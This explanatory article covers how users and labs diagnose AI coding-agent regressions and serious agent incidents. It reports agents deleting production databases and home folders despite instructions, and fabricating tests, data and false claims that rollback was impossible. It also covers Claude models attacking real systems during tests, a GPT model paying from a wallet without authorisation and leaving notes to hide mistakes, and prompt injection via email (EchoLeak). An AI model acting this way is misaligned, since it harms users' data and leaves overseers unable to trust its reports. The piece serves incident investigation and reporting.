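Anthropic never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution. When a suspected change is easy to reverse, a lab doesn't have to wait for a perfect reproduction. It does need a test that would catch the bug if it returned. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, an outside programmer who thought Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug was too weak and pointed out that it only printed its outputs.

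### OpenAI traces complaints to the hardware

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's own staff noticed nothing obviously wrong, and its main product figures showed no obvious problem. In late October the company announced an investigation and assigned a small team to work on nothing else for a week.

OpenAI changed the `/feedback` command first. Users could now label a report as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a note. Engineers could also trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had served it. They were soon triaging more than 100 issues a day.

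OpenAI wanted enough reports to notice if one group of machines drew unusually many complaints, so even a vague report is useful if the lab can match it to a machine. One report of a "bad result" explains very little, but 50 from one type of hardware would be a strong lead. Windows Error Reporting used crash reports in the same way to find a faulty device driver.

OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, and removed more than 60 feature flags to reduce the number of possible causes. The team then listed hypotheses and tested them one by one. Tibo describes the results:

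| Hypothesis | How the team tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some hardware gives worse results | Evaluations on each type, and a statistical model of which users kept coming back | Slight problems on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed |
| Compaction harms long sessions | Evaluations with different numbers of compactions | Performance fell as compactions increased, so OpenAI improved the process and added a warning |
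| A newer version of Codex is worse | Evaluations of every version since 0.40 | No decline, and about 10% fewer tokens from version 0.45 |
| Web search or new prompts cause the decline | Evaluations of each | No contribution found |
| The server changes what the model receives | A second review of over 100 code changes, and a comparison of the tokens sent | Two extra line breaks, with no effect on performance |

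The review of the sampling code also found the language-switching bug mentioned earlier. In OpenAI's example, Codex explains in English where a program uses a certain function, then finishes the answer in Korean. Even if the bug affected 0.25% of sessions, the top of OpenAI's estimate, an engineer would need to run about 1,200 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Users had already reported it, and the symptom was distinctive enough for engineers to match the reports to the bug.

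The team found no single large fault that explained the complaints, and concluded that several smaller problems had combined with gradual shifts in behaviour, some encouraged by new features such as compaction. Sessions were about as long as before, but a growing share used compaction, and people's setups included more outside tools. The team could draw conclusions only about what it tested, and it missed the library-path bug described earlier.

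### Two experiments that hid a bug

Anthropic had another run of complaints in March and April 2026, this time about Claude Code. The models and servers were working normally, but Anthropic had made three changes to the product:

| Change | Dates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Old reasoning cleared after an idle hour, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
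| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The effort change and the reasoning bug overlapped for almost two weeks, and Anthropic added the word limits six days after fixing the bug. To users, this looked like one long, intermittent decline. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the problems.

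Anthropic lowered the effort deliberately. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and users had complained that high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen. The tests couldn't measure whether people would prefer better results or shorter waits. Anthropic restored high effort after users said they would rather wait.

The reasoning bug produced two symptoms that seemed unrelated. Claude became forgetful, and some users used up their allowance sooner than expected. Anthropic believes the same bug caused both, because removing the reasoning also stopped the server from reusing work saved from earlier requests. Software that groups complaints by symptom would probably have separated these reports.

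Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how messages were queued. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

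To reproduce the failure, an engineer had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it. A user might have supplied that clue without recognizing it, by writing "it was fine until I came back from lunch". The timestamps in a raw session would also show the gap.

Anthropic says that users who ran `/feedback` or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems. It also promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, so that internal experiments would be less likely to hide a fault again.

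### Issue 42796: strong observations and a doubtful diagnosis

The best-known complaint from that period was issue 42796 in the Claude Code tracker. Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI, posted it, but most of it was an analysis that Claude wrote from Ben Vanik's logs. Press coverage often treated the issue as Laurenzo's work alone. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Laurenzo. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same analysis and says that Claude produced it from benvanik's own data.

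It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April 2026. Several measures of the agent's behaviour became much worse:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

According to the analysis, the cause was a cut in Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic concealed by removing reasoning from the transcripts. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed this on the forum Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny, writing that the change hid the reasoning from view but didn't reduce it. Claude might have mistaken the missing text in the saved sessions for a lack of reasoning. Cherny pointed to two other changes, the lower default effort and "adaptive thinking", a mode in which the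 model decides how long to reason. Adaptive thinking had become the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6.

Cherny's objection is only partly convincing. The analysis had allowed for the hidden text by estimating the reasoning's length from its encrypted signature. In 7,146 blocks where both the reasoning and the signature were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the reasoning's length had already fallen by about two thirds in late February, before Anthropic began hiding the text. If the estimate is right, hiding the reasoning didn't cause the decline.

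The analysis can't show what that was, because too much else changed at the same time. Opus 4.6 was a new model, and Vanik went from running one to three sessions at once in February to five to ten or more in March, across more projects. The baseline is also short, because most of January's logs were gone, and unstable. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, and both weeks fall in the "good" period.

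Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Vanik used a script that detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and made Claude continue working. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but Vanik had added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script may not have existed in the earlier period. The analysis also calls 5 p.m. the worst hour for reasoning, with an estimated 423 characters, but its table gives a lower figure, 373, for 7 p.m. from a larger sample.

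Neither side turned out to be completely right. The earliest of the three changes that Anthropic confirmed was on 4 March, so none of them can explain a decline that began in mid-February. But the reasoning bug was still active when Cherny replied in early April. Another user in the discussion insisted that the default settings weren't the only problem, because Claude rushed to finish even on high effort. That suspicion was reasonable, though nobody showed that the bug had affected that user's sessions.

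Because the issue presented its diagnosis as the main finding, much of the argument was about hidden reasoning. The issue could instead have begun with what happened: "Since mid-February, Claude Code reads about two files before each edit, down from more than six. We also changed models and ran more sessions during this time." The suspected cut in reasoning could have followed under its own heading. Anthropic could then have rejected that explanation and still had a measured change to investigate.

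### What five feedback IDs revealed

In the same discussion, Cherny asked users to run `/bug` after a bad session and post the feedback ID, so the team could see whether there was a fault or the result was "within variance". One user, JamesSwift, posted five IDs with almost no commentary.

Cherny read all five transcripts. The telemetry showed that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the explanation. Claude had made up several facts, including a version of the payment company Stripe's interface, the end of a Git commit ID and a list of software packages. The model had produced no reasoning on each of those turns. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

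JamesSwift couldn't have seen this on the screen, and a long written complaint wouldn't have included it. With the IDs, an engineer could look up the wrong answers and the lab's record of how the model had produced them.

The finding still didn't confirm that a lack of reasoning caused the fabrications. Cherny didn't say how many turns without reasoning had been correct, and a model may skip reasoning on many easy turns without harm. The suggested workaround, which turned off adaptive thinking and gave the model a fixed amount of reasoning, was a better test. If a lack of reasoning was the cause, the workaround should have made the fabrications rarer.

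JamesSwift tried turning off adaptive thinking, soon got similarly poor results and posted three more session IDs. In one of these sessions, Claude again made up an answer without researching it. JamesSwift concluded that the change wasn't the solution. Another user said the same setting made a huge difference, but couldn't provide any session IDs. Neither user counted good and bad runs, so their accounts don't show whether the workaround helped. With JamesSwift's IDs, the lab can at least check whether the new failures also came from turns without reasoning.

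Five transcripts couldn't have shown the gradual change that Vanik measured over two months. The ideal report of a long decline would probably include a simple measure over time and a few IDs from typical bad sessions. Users should collect the IDs as they go. JamesSwift had to reopen old sessions to get them and called this a chore.

### Closed issues and hidden settings

Anthropic closed issue 42796 after Cherny's first reply. Some people on Hacker News were then confused to read that Cherny had found a possible problem with adaptive thinking. One asked why the closed issue didn't mention the problem or the workaround, since not everyone affected would be reading a forum. Others accused Anthropic of closing issues to protect its image. A more sympathetic commenter noted that the transcripts had arrived in the five hours between Cherny's replies, so the later reply didn't necessarily contradict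 the earlier one.

Both the confused and the sympathetic commenter have a point. An engineer can reasonably reject one explanation and later find evidence for another. But when a lab closes an issue, users can't tell whether it has fixed the bug, found a duplicate, rejected the diagnosis or decided there is no fault. Labs could prevent much of the suspicion by giving a one-line reason and updating it when new evidence arrives.

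Users also complained that they couldn't tell which settings they were testing. One lost about a day of work before noticing that the default effort had dropped. Anthropic had announced the change in a message inside Claude Code and later made the setting more visible, but people evidently still missed it. Others struggled to work out whether "ultrathink", a word users could type to request more reasoning, meant more or less effort than the "max" setting.

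The system prompt was even harder to check, because users got no message when it changed. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who objected to Anthropic changing the prompt after publishing benchmarks that relied on an older version, and asked the company to at least tell people. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later.

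Labs have good reasons to be slow to confirm a fault. They receive too many reports to answer individually, many are duplicates, and agents' performance varies so much that some users will have a run of bad sessions even when nothing has changed. Anthropic gave this normal variation as a reason for its slow start in both 2025 and 2026. These reasons don't explain why a lab would omit a change to a prompt or a default from its public release notes. A dated entry would take minutes to write, and users could compare it with the day their trouble began. After the 2026 case, Anthropic promised to explain product decisions through a new account on X and in threads on GitHub.

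In the forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, some OpenAI users wrote that the model ignored instructions, and others that it was slow or stopped responding. OpenAI's support staff replied that a recent fix had addressed "this issue". One user asked when, because they hadn't seen a new release, and others reported that the trouble continued. Because the thread covered several symptoms, a fix for one could easily have left the others unchanged.

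Support then asked users to reproduce the problem in a new chat, run `/feedback`, and email the session ID with a short summary. This would give the team a fresh record to examine, but a failure that depends on a long history may not appear in a new chat. The user should still try it, say whether the problem recurs, and include the original session's ID.

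## What more is needed when the agent caused harm or misled the user?

Trying again in a new chat is dangerous when the agent has deleted a database, because the second attempt could delete whatever the first one missed, though retrying is reasonable when an agent has only been slow or forgetful. After a serious failure, the lab also needs information that an ordinary bug report doesn't include, namely what permissions the agent had, what people had told it, what evidence it had about its situation, whether it disclosed its actions, and what damage followed.

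### Mistake, attack, recklessness or deception?

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test records, and it deletes a company's live customer records instead. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Misunderstanding: the request was vague or someone had mislabelled the database, and nothing the agent read suggested that the records were live.
- Injected instruction: an attacker had planted text in a web page, email or file telling the agent to delete the records, and the agent obeyed it.
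- Recklessness: the agent had signs that the records were live, or had no permission to touch them, and went ahead without checking.
- Deception: the agent hid the deletion, or gave the user an account that its own context contradicted.

Permission can mean what the settings allowed or what the user had agreed to. An agent with full access to a computer can delete any file on it, but the user may have authorised only a small cleanup. A report should describe both, and quote any prohibition exactly. If the user had written "don't touch the customer database" and the agent changed it anyway, a misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation.

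An injected instruction usually reaches the model in a tool result, so the user may never see it. Without the web page or email that contained it, a lab could easily mistake an attack for recklessness by the agent. If the agent deleted records, for example, and the lab finds planted text, the lab has to remove the text and run the agent again from the same point to see whether the agent would have deleted them anyway.

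Knowing what information the agent had helps to separate misunderstanding from recklessness. For example, an agent that had read a settings file labelling the database "production" two steps earlier had a warning, but an agent that never saw the file did not.

To identify deception, the lab needs the agent's exact statement and what was in its context when it made the statement. "I haven't deleted anything" may be an honest error if compaction had removed the deletion from the context, but that is much less plausible if the deletion was the previous step.

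The damage is less useful for finding the cause, because a small mistake can erase a disk and a deliberate lie may do no damage. But the lab can use it to judge how urgent the case is and compare it with what the agent claimed.

One run can also involve several of these problems, such as a reckless deletion followed by a false account of it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from the AI testing organisation METR, scores overreach and deception separately. It notes that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes the incidents harder to grade.

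### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was writing publicly about building software with Replit, a coding service with its own agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database*, 2025). Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered the agent had deleted a live company database.

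Lemkin had declared a freeze and repeatedly told the agent not to make changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent also reportedly produced fabricated test results and fake data. Lemkin posted screenshots of replies in which the agent admitted the deletion. It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the agent's admission that it had deleted data from the production database. But the agent's claim that a rollback would not work was false. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) describes Lemkin as recovering the data manually, but his own post is the better source on the recovery.

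The agent wrongly said that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin thought it had either made this up or not known about the recovery options. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that covered database changes. We don't know whether that guide was in the agent's context. If it was, the answer looks much worse than if the agent had only a general idea of how databases work. A log would show whether the agent had the guide and whether it tried a rollback before answering.

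The evidence about the deletion has similar gaps. The screenshots show what the agent told Lemkin, but an investigator would also want the command that deleted the data, the result it returned, and the model's context just before the command. That context would show whether the freeze instruction was still there or the harness had dropped it.

Replit could act without knowing why the model deleted the data, because separating development and production databases makes sense whatever the reason. The same is true of capping order size in the trading incident. Masad wrote that an agent working in development had reached production data, and that this "should never be possible". The company began separating the databases automatically, improved its rollback system, and worked on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code.

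### The deleted home folders

A year later, several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. One was the technology investor Matt Shumer, who lost almost everything in the home folder of a Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a subagent got a folder's location wrong during a cleanup and ran a command to delete the home folder. Shumer stopped it partway.

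Shumer's report included a screenshot of the deletion command and an acknowledgment that Shumer had given the agent full access to the computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The command and the permission setting are more useful to an engineer than an apology from the agent.

OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that Codex had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), said most of the deletions happened when users had turned on full access and were running Codex without its protections, including automatic review. He said the model tried to set a temporary folder as HOME, the environment variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

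Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". The repeated technical error makes deception an unlikely explanation for these deletions. It doesn't rule out recklessness, because a careful agent would check a folder's location before permanently deleting it. Sottiaux also wrote that this was the most common pattern, so some deletions may have had other causes. In another user's case, the agent wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests" on a live database, which sounds like a different failure.

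Users had complained of similar losses earlier. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a forum post from March, a Codex user describes files disappearing from the desktop and several project folders. The user gives the date, the approximate time with its time zone, the application, the model (GPT-5.4), the operating system and the mode (also full access). The model and operating system were different, so we can't assume it was the same bug. But a lab that receives several reports with these details can notice that they share a setting.

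### What should an incident report include?

The chain of causes that Ezell and colleagues look for behind an incident is an idea from safety research in fields such as aviation. They sort the causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the system prompt and the harness.
- Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as vague instructions, a tool with too much access, or a web page with malicious text.
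- Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, make a sound decision or carry out an action properly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

In the home-folder deletions, the decision to clear a temporary folder was harmless, but the agent carried it out incorrectly. Full access was a contextual factor because it let a small error destroy a user's files.

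Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential information, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The malicious email was a contextual factor, and the failure of Copilot's software to catch it was a system factor. The model may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Public advisories don't contain enough information to tell which happened. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and its output.

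Much of this evidence is too sensitive for an ordinary report, so Ezell and colleagues divide it between the report and the records that companies should keep for investigators:

| Subject | What the report should include | What the developer should keep |
|---|---|---|
| The run | A redacted log, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs for the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
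| The system | The exact model and system version, settings that aren't sensitive, and links to public documentation | Training details and a log of changes to each version |
| The tools | Names, versions, what each tool can do or reach, and whether it needs a login | Each action and response, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

They also suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account. In severe cases, investigators may need secure access to the same model version to reconstruct what happened.

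This division suits users because they don't have to supply training details or hidden reasoning. Its weakness is that companies adopt it voluntarily, so a developer can investigate its agent thoroughly and still choose not to publish an embarrassing cause.

A report needs more information when someone has attacked the agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Its main additions to Ezell and colleagues' proposal are records of what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, who delegated each task, which sources the system trusted, and what agents sent one another.

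They also separate what an agent could do from what it did:

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Autonomy by design and in practice | Whether a person could have stopped the action, and whether anyone approved it |
| Available tools and tools used | Whether the agent had more access than the task needed |
| Agent identity and chain of delegation | Whose permissions the agent used, and which person or agent asked for the action |
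| Source of each piece of data | Where a planted instruction entered |
| Messages between agents | Whether the instruction spread from one agent to another |

For example, if an agent wrote code that exposes private data and a person reviewed and approved it, the investigation has to cover that approval too. There may have been no approval if the user had authorised the agent to work continuously. In Shumer's case, the chain of delegation would show whether the main agent had asked the subagent to delete anything.

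Memory records matter because an attack may begin long before anyone notices it. An attacker could plant an instruction that the agent saves in one session and follows months later. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short to trace such an attack to its start.

The list is preliminary, and nobody has yet shown that reports with all these fields lead to more confirmed causes. One field is for the authentication tokens the agent used, but a user should name the account and its permissions instead of pasting a working token into the report. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could cause an incident just to get confidential information into the resulting report, and that a compromised agent may alter its own logs.

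### How Anthropic assessed four break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was instructed to find secret information on a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In July, Anthropic thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and partly withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

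For the new assessment, researchers read the models' reasoning and actions, then paused copies of the runs to ask questions. They also examined the models' internal activity and re-ran parts of the sessions with edited evidence. They studied the first three incidents in depth and the fourth only briefly.

| Model | How it treated the evidence | What Anthropic concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It explained away strong signs that it was on the real internet | Biased reasoning and reckless behaviour, and the most worrying case |
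| Internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a replica | Biased reasoning, but some concern about real-world effects |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed it had permission | Reckless, because it didn't check |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It treated outside systems as part of the exercise | Less worrying, partly because it tried to abandon the task eight times |

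A lab shouldn't simply accept the explanation that an agent thought it was in a simulation, as one Mythos 5 run shows. Researchers showed each tool result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but during the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then changed the evidence just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading malicious software to a public repository. With stronger signs that the system was real, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time. If it had simply misunderstood its situation, better evidence should have made more difference. When told directly that the system was on the public internet, it stopped using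 the original route, but in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence, mainly evidence about what was permitted. It acted against the real company's website in about 69% of unedited re-runs. Adding a record showing that the business was several years old barely changed this (67%), since the model was already treating the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted lowered the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero.

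The timing of a prohibition mattered too. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it could touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of re-runs if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. We can't assume that Replit's agent behaved the same way, but this is a good reason for users to report when they gave an instruction as well as what it was.

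Anthropic found no attempt to conceal actions in any of the four incidents, but some of what the models wrote may still be unreliable. When researchers asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, it acknowledged some in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers it was told would stay private. This difference is weak evidence about what happened during the run, because it is small and the researchers added the questions afterwards.

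The edited sessions also have limits as evidence, because another model simulated some of the tool results, AI graders classified much of the output, and Anthropic was judging its own models. Anthropic has given METR access to the transcripts and its staff for an independent investigation, which could test these conclusions.

### What evidence do OpenAI's cases use?

OpenAI began publishing cases of agent misbehaviour under a voluntary framework in September 2026. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first six. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that there were 19 by mid-October.

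Much of the evidence comes from the models' reasoning. In one case, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet during a test and made an unauthorised payment. In its reasoning, it questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This looks much more like recklessness than a misunderstanding, because the model recognised that it might not have permission and went ahead without asking anyone.

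In another case, closer to deception, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes during training for its own later work, including "Be transparent only if asked". OpenAI found many such notes and concluded that they were meant to conceal mistakes or misaligned behaviour. The notes are stronger evidence of deception than a false statement alone, because they record a plan to withhold information before the model answers anyone.

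Logs can also show that an ordinary-looking error is more serious than it seems. One model answered a routine question about earnings in a California county with invented data. Someone who saw only the answer might have reported a wrong figure. The log showed that the model had used exposed credentials without authorisation and made up the data after failing to find it. A user who reports a suspicious figure should therefore include the session ID, even if the mistake seems minor.

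A model's reasoning is an incomplete record of why it acted, and it may be becoming less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour. If that decline continues, labs will need tool logs and edited re-runs even more.

### Who finds serious incidents?

| Incident | Who found or first published it |
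|---|---|
| Replit database deletion | The user |
| GPT-5.6 file deletions | Users, after which OpenAI identified the common conditions |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Anthropic, by searching its own test records |
| Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in a British government test | The UK AI Security Institute |
| Two incidents in outside tests of OpenAI models | OpenAI's testing partners |
| Agents' posts on a German wiki | Outside researchers published it before OpenAI did |
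| Four cases OpenAI added in October | OpenAI, which learned of three of them months later |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates the British case from the cases that Anthropic found itself. OpenAI (2026) describes the incidents its testing partners identified.

When an incident happens in a lab's own tests, the lab has the full record but can still miss the incident. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that contained the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

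Outsiders have to work from whatever traces remain. In the wiki case, researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned site for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) explains that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. Someone whose agent has altered a shared document or website should also save the edit history of that document or site.

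Users are best placed to notice damage on their own machines, which a lab may know nothing about until someone complains.

### What should the user do first?

1. Stop the agent. The user should end the program, check for subagents that are still running, and cancel any passwords or tokens the agent could still use. Asking the agent to repair the damage gives it another chance to make things worse.

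2. Copy the evidence before repairing anything. This includes the raw session, the tool log and a record of the damage. In Replit's case, the quick-start guide warned that a rollback also discards later conversation with the agent, so restoring the database could erase the best evidence of why it needed restoring. If files are missing, the copies should go on another drive, because new data can overwrite deleted files that are still recoverable. If money is leaving an account, stopping the loss comes before saving logs.

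3. Check recovery options independently. Lemkin's agent was wrong about the rollback, so the user should consult the product's documentation or support staff before accepting that data is gone.

4. Never repeat the failure on live systems. Any new attempt needs invented data and test accounts on an isolated machine, and "not retried" is enough for the report.

5. Use a private security channel if the report contains a planted instruction that might still work, a way into someone's system, or other people's data. A public bug tracker would give the same information to attackers. An employee should also tell their company's security team, which may need to warn customers or other organisations.

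### Who must report to the authorities?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

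- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

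The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deleting the database and home folders would apparently not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets separate deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, not the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, starting when the developer becomes aware of it. The wiki posts don't fit neatly into any of these categories, so an incident can reveal worrying behaviour without creating a clear duty to report it.

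These duties fall on developers, and an ordinary user doesn't have to decide whether a failure meets the legal definition. SB 53 does let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state. A company that uses an agent may have other obligations, for example under privacy law if the agent exposed customers' data. A developer may first learn of an incident from a user's report, so the user should keep a copy showing when they sent it.
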